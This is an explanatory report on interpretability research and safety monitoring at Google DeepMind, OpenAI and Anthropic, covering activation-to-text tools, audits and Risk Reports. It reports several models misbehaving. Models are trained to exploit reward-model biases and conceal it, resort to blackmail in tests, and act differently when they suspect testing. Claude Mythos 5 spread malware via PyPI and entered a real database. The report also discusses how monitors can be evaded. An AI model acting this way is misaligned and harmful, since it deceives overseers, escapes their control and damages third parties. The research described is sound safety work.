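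The researchers tried and rejected several methods, including one that removed the unwanted concept from the corrections that training makes to the network. They eventually removed it from the activations during training. For a concept with a single direction *u* of length 1, this means replacing the activations *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*

If *a* is (3, 4) and *u* is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). This removes the part of the activations that represented the concept, so the model cannot use the concept to improve its training score and has to learn the task some other way. Among other things, the method prevented emergent misalignment, which OpenAI's team had also studied.

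This is close to the kind of problem Marks had recommended, and the result is objective because the model either learns the cue or doesn't. But success on a current model is limited evidence about future ones. According to the companion post, enough training pressure makes every such method fail, and better data is an extremely strong alternative. A company would also have to change its training systems considerably to use the method in production.

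The team judged its past work on SAEs by the same standard and still valued them for discovery. In one project the team supervised, researchers studying false statements by models used SAEs and found features that seemed to be active only for people or things the model knew facts about. Steering with those features could make a model invent an answer to a question it would otherwise have declined to answer. But SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

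### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Some researchers who do similar work place less weight on proxy tasks. Jack Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. His group at Anthropic usually explores an interesting question freely until it finds something. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually successful, but attributes this partly to good judgement and to having early access, unlike most researchers, to new frontier models, where there is a lot left to discover.

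A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that work such as making models ignore signs that they are being tested could shift from fixing models to gathering evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work like this, and that methods such as monitoring chains of thought could be what prevents a catastrophe. They disagreed about whether these methods could reliably reduce the risk without a deeper theory of intelligence, a question no proxy task can settle.

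*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more specific problem. The pragmatic approach compares resource-intensive interpretability methods with methods that need fewer resources and no access to a model's internals. The methods that win this comparison survive, but they may not be the ones that produce understanding. That is a drawback if understanding takes a long time to become useful. But the team's experience with reconstruction scores shows that researchers can also spend a long time on a measure of understanding without learning much.

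### Gao's defence of the ambitious approach

Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's paper on GPT-4's features, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), arguing that fully understanding neural networks is still worth attempting. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's team.

Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a software fault by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs, may expose several false assumptions at once. He thinks a full understanding of a network would do the same, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they would if a model were scheming. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and developers are more likely to foresee when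 a safety method will stop working if they know why it works.

He agrees with Google DeepMind's team that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious research can get it without practical tasks. One test is to write an explanation of each feature, predict its activations from the explanation alone, replace the real activations with the predictions, and see whether the model still works. Another is to remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones.

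To show that the field is advancing, Gao compares two circuits for simple behaviours of similar complexity. In 2022 researchers explained one with more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, over 1,500 in total. His team's later circuits used about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits the comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier researchers studied an existing model and his team trained new ones to be easy to understand, but he thinks his team could extend the method to existing models. He hopes the field can produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2.

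One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter asked why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if Gao would settle for a good but incomplete explanation. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. If developers train a model not to set off a probe, the model may learn to hide what the probe detects, whereas a fuller understanding might let them fix the cause.

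Gao and Google DeepMind's team agree that researchers can fool themselves and need objective tests, but they disagree about which tests count. The team wants to judge ambitious work by what it makes possible on practical tasks, as it now judges SAEs. Gao accepts faithfulness to the model as a goal in itself because he expects the practical benefits to come later. His evidence shows that small circuits have become much simpler, but not yet that this helps with a frontier model. If AGI arrives in two to five years, a possibility the team takes seriously, there may not be time to find out. Both groups could still be right to continue, since neither approach is certain to work and the field can pursue both.

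### What the team did next

On December 19, 2025, less than three weeks after publishing its pragmatic vision, the team released Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) described as a microscope for the Gemma models. It combines SAEs with transcoders, similar networks that predict the output of part of the model from its input, so that researchers can follow a computation as well as inspect its results. The company suggested using it to study jailbreaks and cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what happens inside it.

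The release is consistent with the team's criticism of SAEs, because the team still thinks SAEs are good for studying unexpected behaviour, and many outside researchers could not pay the large initial cost of training them. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that the purpose was to support external research on Gemma 3, and confirmed that the team had moved "most of our effort to other topics". Its newer work included probes for detecting misuse, and AI agents that compare two models and report how their behaviour differs.

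Much of what the team published in 2026 was about training and did not involve activations. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. On tests of alignment, safety and cheating, the resulting models behaved very much like the finished products, which had also been through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The team had not expected this, and concluded that SFT was a good place to intervene in Gemini, though perhaps not in other companies' models.

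Deleting bad examples from the fine-tuning data, the obvious intervention, often works poorly. To find out why, the Google DeepMind team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo, an open model, and varied who had written the responses. When trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model would resort to blackmail in a test scenario and deny that documents were from 2026. It did both far less when trained on Olmo's original responses.

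The researchers then changed only the prompts that mentioned dates, one of several subsets that made up roughly 5 to 10% of the data. Gemini's responses to those prompts were enough to produce the confusion about dates, and replacing them with Olmo's prevented it. But deleting the same prompts had almost no effect, probably because the remaining Gemini responses contained enough of the same tendencies to bring the behaviour back. Developers may therefore do better to replace bad examples with good ones than to delete them.

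The researchers swapped training responses between two models and compared this method to activation patching, an interpretability technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones matter. The experiment is a good example of what the team means by comparative advantage, because it used a skill from interpretability without looking inside a model.

In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, the team trained Gemini 3 Flash to have chosen traits and values, first on documents describing Gemini as having those traits, then on artificial conversations in which Gemini displayed them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples. This work is further from traditional interpretability than anything the team did with SAEs, because the aim was to change the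 model rather than explain it.

The team still studies what models compute internally. Shah and Farquhar say a key goal of its interpretability work is to prepare for models without a readable chain of thought. Some future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and researchers would need to translate those numbers to know what the model was considering. The team has already examined this problem in DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that passes such numbers between the steps in which it writes its answer. Nanda also helped introduce WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions for testing tools that turn activations into text, though not all of his 2026 publications were team projects.

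### Did the team lose staff or compute?

There seem to be no public figures for the team's staff or compute before and after the change. The team does not seem to have been shrinking when the change began, since Google DeepMind was hiring in early 2025 for a new applied interpretability group within Nanda's team, run day to day by Arthur Conmy. In the advertisement, the company already described itself as "relatively pessimistic" about the kinds of SAE studied so far.

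In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) invited applications in every area of the wider safety team's recent work, including interpretability. Google DeepMind told applicants that the safety team had "significant leadership support" and "substantial amounts of compute". These are recruiters' descriptions of the whole safety team, so they don't show how much support or compute went to interpretability.

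Counting the people who still do interpretability is also hard. The team published its studies of fine-tuning under its own name, but Shah and Farquhar list those studies under Deep Alignment, a newer area that works closely with the developers of Gemini. The same researchers may have worked in both areas, or some may have moved. If half the team switched from studying activations to studying training data, its headcount would stay the same, but the company would have half as many people studying activations.

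The team denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. It says it has a lot of autonomy and points out that researchers outside the AI companies had made similar arguments. A team under pressure would probably say the same, but the failed experiments were reason enough to change direction. Its managers may still have helped persuade it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team thanks Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team, for being right about many of these points "well before we were".

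## What did Anthropic promise for 2027, and what is its team working on now?

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". He did not define the terms, but on any ordinary reading, results from the closest published tests fall well short of that goal. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that its monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. By then, fully explaining neural networks was no longer the team's main aim, and the team was putting more effort into monitoring models and finding out why they misbehave.

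### A goal and a separate forecast

Amodei wrote that interpretability was in a race with AI, which was advancing quickly, and that interpretability was behind. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they worked. He did not think the race was all or nothing, because every advance in interpretability lets researchers find more of a model's problems.

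Amodei gave no odds of reaching the 2027 goal, so it was not a forecast. It was also a weak commitment, because he did not say how much Anthropic would spend on it or what would happen if the company missed it. He wrote only that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in startups. OpenAI's compute pledge was ambiguous, but it did specify an amount.

In the essay, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He compared this to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, treat what they found with further training, and scan it again. He did not explain how the 2027 goal differed from this forecast. The goal was presumably meant to be easier, since it covers only "most" problems and does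 not mention very advanced AI. If his forecasts for powerful AI and for the scan were both right, powerful AI would arrive three to nine years before the scan.

Amodei therefore encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He warned that Anthropic would try to make it a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and wrote that competitors who disliked that idea should invest more too.

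He did not want governments to require scans yet, because nobody knew what such a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He also favoured restricting chip exports to China, arguing that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to get interpretability ready. Such restrictions also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, so he had a business reason to support them, though he had done so long before this essay.

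In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies could slow AI development to address risks, even within democracies. Anthropic has since become more open to the idea. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, it promised to publish proposals on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it decided not to. A slower pace would give interpretability researchers some of the time Amodei feared they lacked.

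### What would count as reaching the goal?

Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic tested a detector on 100 conversations with a problem planted by researchers and 10,000 clean ones. The detector finds 80 of the planted problems and wrongly flags 5% of the clean conversations. Whether that fulfills the promise depends on what its undefined words mean.

| Conversations | Alarm | No alarm |
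|---|---|---|
| 100 with a planted problem | 80 | 20 |
| 10,000 clean | 500 | 9,500 |

The detector has found most of the problems, but only 80 of its 580 alarms, about 14%, are real. If an investigator needed a day to check each alarm, they would spend 500 of the 580 days on false alarms. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise only 10 false alarms, and 89% of its alarms would be real. Both detectors find 80% of the problems, and the word "reliably" leaves it unclear whether the first one is good enough.

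Reliability also depends on how common the problems are. If only 10 conversations had a problem and the detector still found 80% of them, it would raise 8 real alarms and 500 false ones. Serious misbehaviour by a finished model is probably rare, so Anthropic's monitors would face something closer to this case.

"Most model problems" is also unclear. Suppose 75 of the 100 planted problems were flattery and 25 were attempts at sabotage. A detector that found all the flattery and 5 cases of sabotage would score 80% while missing four-fifths of the cases that matter more. The testers also know the total only because they planted the problems. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so nobody can directly measure whether a tool has found most of them.

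Even the deadline is ambiguous. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

Amodei raised a further difficulty in a footnote, which is that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. He wanted interpretability to serve as a test that the model has not been trained to pass. He therefore advised companies to be very hesitant to train production models on the output of interpretability tools, and not to consult the tools too often during one training run. A detector that is reliable at first could become less reliable through Anthropic's own use of it.

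### Searching for a planted objective

The closest thing to a test of the goal is an audit of a model whose main problem the organizers already know. Anthropic ran the first such audit as a game with four teams of human investigators. Amodei cited an audit of this kind in his essay and reported that several teams had succeeded and that some had used interpretability tools productively, though he did not say they needed the tools.

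Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the planted problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI model that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. The fake paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

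To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows about the supposed errors of reward models and is exploiting them. Noticing a symptom, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, is not enough.

Bricken and colleagues later gave this job to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same text as the target model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the SAE had mainly been a complicated way to search the training data for something incriminating. That would be much less useful on a real model, where the bad data might be very rare or there might be no particular documents to find.

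### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into ordinary sentences. It consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations *h* from one point in a text and generates a short explanation *z*. The reconstructor receives only *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activations. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². If *ĥ* is close to *h*, the explanation must have preserved much of the information in *h*.

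The researchers scored the result by comparing it with always guessing the average activations, *h̄*:

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't reward explanations for being readable or true. A verbalizer that has never seen activations as input writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. That alone usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In early experiments without this step, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their scores rose. The two parts could also have developed a private code inside normal-looking sentences. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their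 bullet points. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

They also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the NLA's explanation indicated that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

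The main weakness of NLAs is that they produce false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included a false statement that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for statements about the text, because they had no way to check statements about the model's internal reasoning, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

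### How well did the auditors do?

For the audit, the researchers trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text without the invented documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the target's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

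This is a large improvement on a hard task, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. If ten attempts were independent, there would be a 72 to 80% chance that at least one would succeed, but Anthropic would need some way to recognise the right report among up to ten, most of them wrong. The published comparison includes no models without a problem to find, so it gives no false alarm rate.

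Two choices probably made the task easier than a real audit. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for this problem. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network never mentioned reward models, though they often mentioned the individual biases. An auditor facing an unknown problem would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the older rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports, but the change favours the tool they were testing.

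Auditors with an NLA found about as many odd behaviours as auditors without one, but the NLA helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost at once, and the NLA made no difference. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test.

The paper lists Anthropic as its only affiliation, and its authors include Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing. Mossing previously led OpenAI's interpretability team and had apparently moved to Anthropic by May 2026. It is unclear who has led OpenAI's team since. Counting his move, five of the six known moves between the three companies have been to Anthropic, but that is still too few to show that talent is concentrating there. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original method while in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

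### Detecting what a model does not say

NLAs did better at detecting when a model suspects a test without saying so, a problem closer to Anthropic's daily work. The researchers generated explanations at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They found signs of awareness in 16% of responses on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% on ordinary conversations from Claude's website.

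Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered the model away from it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

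These results show that the measure can rank tests, but 26% is not an exact share of the problems on which the model was aware of being tested. The rule of flagging a response for any one explanation out of 50 is arbitrary. If each explanation had a one in 1,000 chance of being a false alarm (an invented rate), the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of responses written without that awareness, and checking 100 points instead of 50 would nearly double that. The rule can also miss awareness. On a test in which the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer responses than reading them did, apparently because the model stated its suspicion in a small part of a long response and the random points fell elsewhere.

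The other obstacle is compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each token position it explains, so a 10,000-token conversation would need about 5 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to explain conversations much longer than that, and infeasible to explain every token while training a production model. SAEs and linear probes are less expressive but might scale that far.

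### The change of priorities in December 2026

Lindsey announced the team's new priorities on December 3, 2026. The old agenda was to break a network into interpretable components and describe how they interact to produce its behaviour. By 2025 Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the company had mapped about 3% at most. It had also traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, out of an expected several million.

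Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now favours research that can affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Counted from the announcement, that period ends in June 2028. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

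Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what Anthropic needs. One is that newer models write down less of their thinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute is also worried about monitoring. Its *Technical primer* (2026) repeats the institute's warning from May that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The primer adds that many techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, which also applies to white-box monitoring.

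Models have also begun to do real damage. In 2025 Amodei wrote that no unexpected behaviour had yet reached a major level of concern. By August 2026 Anthropic was dealing with three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a British government test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey thinks interpretability researchers are well placed to find out where such faults come from. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment before harm occurs.

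### What the team is working on

Much of the new work is on white-box monitoring of reasoning a model does not put into words. Lindsey writes that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors. In May the company considered NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, so it has presumably made such tools cheaper or runs them on selected passages.

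The team does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the announcement, reports that they can still find problems that other monitors may miss and warn when a model's internal reasoning looks abnormal. Even a weak monitor can therefore be worth running. If people reading a model's output caught 60 of 100 problems, and a white-box monitor caught half of the other 40, the total would rise to 80, even though the monitor alone might miss most of the 100.

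The team also looks for the root causes of bad behaviour. According to Sina, it changes the context in which a model misbehaved, samples its responses again, examines its activations and tries to locate the components responsible. AI research agents have made some early progress in locating components connected with alignment problems. In 2025, Amodei hoped to automate the search for circuits. The agents' task is narrower, since they start from a known problem instead of trying to map the whole network.

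An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows these steps on a small scale. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and hinted in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without the hint, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's explanations showed that the model had represented which numbers were rewarded. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation and steered the model with the difference, which made it give odd numbers much more often. Steering with a random direction had less effect. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

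The team is continuing some basic research into how models think and how they generalise, or apply what they learned in training to new situations. In his commentary, Sina mentions earlier work on emotions, introspection and personas, and on whether a model has a "global workspace", a set of internal representations that it can both reason with and put into words. The term comes from a theory of human cognition, but Sina rightly cautions that finding something similar in a model would not show that it is conscious like a person.

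The workspace study also produced a practical tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out a model's intermediate concepts. Anthropic improved it in October. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averages many such tables, taken from different places in a text, and a few bad ones can distort the average. If three tables give the strength of an effect as 1.0, 1.2 and −4.0, the average is −0.6, although two of the three values are close to 1.1. For the new lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey group similar activations, compute a table for each group, and learn how much weight to give each table. In practice, this mostly means ignoring the groups that produce poor readings. The new lens is still a single linear calculation at each layer, so it should take much less compute to run than an NLA, though it lists concepts rather than writing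 explanations.

### Has Anthropic kept the 2027 goal?

Anthropic's public roadmap does not include the goal as of October 19, 2026. Several goals in the roadmap have target dates in 2027, but they concern security, misuse, internal monitoring and policy. Anthropic removes some sensitive material from the public version and shows the full text only to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that oversees the company, so the full version could include an interpretability goal.

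The closest public goal was part of a wider goal of keeping Claude in line with its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. In *Previous goals*, Anthropic says it aimed to use interpretability by October 1, 2026 in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had high confidence in the rest of the wider goal but only moderate confidence in this part. One worry was that applying interpretability to a new model might not be finished before the model's release.

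This is a much lower bar than Amodei's. If behavioural tests found 60 of 100 problems and interpretability found 5 more, the company could fairly say it had gained a meaningful signal, even though interpretability had not detected most of the problems. The lower bar does have the advantage of measuring what interpretability adds. Amodei's wording would count a problem as detected even if a simple conversation with the model had already exposed it.

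Anthropic retired the whole goal on October 19. It wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. It did not say how many problems interpretability had found that behavioural tests had missed. Anthropic was much more specific about its goal of finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards, which it had completed that month. It reported that its automated system had beaten the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other.

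Anthropic says it is considering which goals would be most effective for alignment and will publish more. It does not say in its 2026 roadmap that it has met, changed or abandoned Amodei's goal. That is weak follow-up on a goal the chief executive announced publicly, although he never presented it as part of the roadmap.

### Does the change of direction help?

The new priorities fit Amodei's goal of detecting problems better than the old agenda did in at least one way, since detection may not require a full explanation of the network. An NLA does not explain how a model computes anything, but it helped auditors find a hidden motivation when SAEs, a central tool of the old agenda, did not. With perhaps 3% of one model's concepts mapped in 2025, the old agenda was very unlikely to produce a reliable detector within two years.

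The team has partly conceded the "reliably" part of its promise. A full account of a network would, in principle, show that nothing harmful remained in the parts nobody had looked at. NLAs cannot show this, because they may describe things that are not in the activations and leave out things that a model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a planted backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though mechanistic methods can find it. A team that relies on translation could catch many problems without being able to estimate how many it has missed.

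The production monitors could also weaken the independence that Amodei wanted to protect. Lindsey wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens in training. If Anthropic changes the training whenever a monitor goes off, it may select for models whose misbehaviour the monitor can't detect. It can reduce this risk by reserving some tools for the final audit, but it would then lack useful evidence from those tools while the model is still easy to correct.

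If the deadline is the start of 2027, Anthropic will almost certainly miss it, since less than a month remains and the team does not trust its monitors as a main defence. If the deadline is the end of 2027, Anthropic could still show real progress on a narrower claim, such as that its monitors find most cases of a few specified problems at a stated false alarm rate.

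## How much do decisions about models depend on interpretability?

Interpretability most clearly affects decisions about individual requests. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect people who want help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic appears to use probes for the same purpose. It has had less influence on larger decisions. Anthropic used evidence from inside models to check its safety tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to support its August 2026 estimate of risk, but neither decision seems to have depended on it. OpenAI's best-known safety decisions of 2026 relied on models' behaviour and written reasoning. There seems to be no public case of any of the three holding back a model because of what its interpretability team found.

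A result can matter without changing a decision. If a company checks a model, finds nothing wrong and releases it as planned, the decision still depended on the check as long as a worse result would have stopped the release. Outsiders can judge this most easily when the company announces beforehand which result would stop the release.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes two reasons its researchers had to distrust their tests of the model. As training went on, the model wrote increasingly often that it was in a test. The researchers also trained an SAE on a partly trained version of the model and used it to compare an early version with the finished one. On tests of misbehaviour, several of the ten features that had strengthened most were for fake or fictional content.

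Models rarely do anything harmful after writing that they are in a test, so the model's good test results might not carry over to real use. The researchers could have discarded every response that mentioned a test, but the model might also recognise tests without saying so.

The main experiment used 100 invented situations in which the model had an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students. It learns that a scan may expose the leak, and that it could delete the files during maintenance without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the situations, and in more than 80% it wrote that it might be in a test.

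The researchers then chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE features, and the other four were differences between pairs of prompts. They reran the situations while steering the model away from each direction at every token.

Every direction made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective one, the model misbehaved in 8 to 9% of situations. With most of the others, the rate was between 1 and 5% or stayed at zero. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved, so disturbing its activations was not enough by itself to cause misbehavior.

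The effect was weaker on two other sets of tests.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour before steering | Highest rate after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented situations (100) | over 80% | 0% | 8 to 9% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8 to 9% figure is rough, since eight cases in 100 would be consistent with a true rate of about 4 to 15%, and the highest of 14 results is likely partly luck. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by trial and error. Steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, since in the example about the leak the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions combined the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well.

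The same example is also the best evidence that the method was worth using. The model's original response had not mentioned a test, yet steering the model away from the idea of one changed what it did, which reading the response would not have revealed. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model from outside, could say only that the model's low rates of deception might be "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", whereas Anthropic's researchers could estimate how large the effect was.

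Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. It concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the model's improvement over earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4, already on the market, misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 situations and in over 40% of the sabotage tests, so even the steered Sonnet 4.5 looked no worse. A much higher rate in the steered model would have been hard to reconcile with a release, but Anthropic does not appear to have set a limit in advance, so it is unclear what rate would have prevented one.

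### What the August 2026 Risk Report depends on

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report, which assessed the chance that its models would cause a catastrophe. The reason it gave was its models' behavior in recent cybersecurity incidents.

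Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reviewed the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside a model, which can exist even when the output looks harmless. Whether a computation is misaligned depends on what a reasonable person would think of it if they fully understood it, perhaps by using "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The definition therefore refers to something nobody can yet observe reliably.

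Anthropic has to estimate the risk from misalignment indirectly. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies the probability that it exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Interpretability could reduce uncertainty about the probability, whether or not it finds misalignment. Monitors, including white-box ones that use the model's internals, could reduce the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

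Most of the argument depends on the claim that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities. The evidence for this is mainly behavioural. In tests, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their chain of thought, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively. A model with these limits would probably have to write about a serious act of sabotage before carrying it out, and Anthropic would probably notice. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

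Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities. He finds the evidence from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text, somewhat reassuring. Internal evidence is a small part of the argument but supports it where behavioural tests are weakest. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have chosen a different rating without this evidence.

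Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, also gave this kind of evidence a modest place, with "Exploratory interpretability investigations" as one subsection among several. That month's assessments already had to deal with reasoning that people cannot read. Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could do some computation outside its visible reasoning, although Anthropic found no evidence that it systematically hid messages there.

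Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. He points out that the company did not notice when models with unintended internet access attacked real websites, and found the attacks only by going back through about 141,000 test runs.

### What interpretability added to the incident investigations

Anthropic investigated four such incidents, all of which it found by searching transcripts. It disclosed three in July and found the fourth, which dated from January 2026, in August. After the first search missed one, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search relied on what the models had written and done, not on their activations.

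Researchers used interpretability when they asked why the models had acted as they did. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. Anthropic later decided it had relied too heavily on those statements.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers and was told, wrongly, that it had no internet access. It uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

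Two behavioural experiments changed Anthropic's view the most. In the first, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only 1% of cases.

In the second, the researchers replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged in 88% of cases that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, the same rate as before. It gave up its original route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

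The researchers then used NLAs and the template lens to look for internal signs of unstated doubt about what the model was writing. The template lens measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word.

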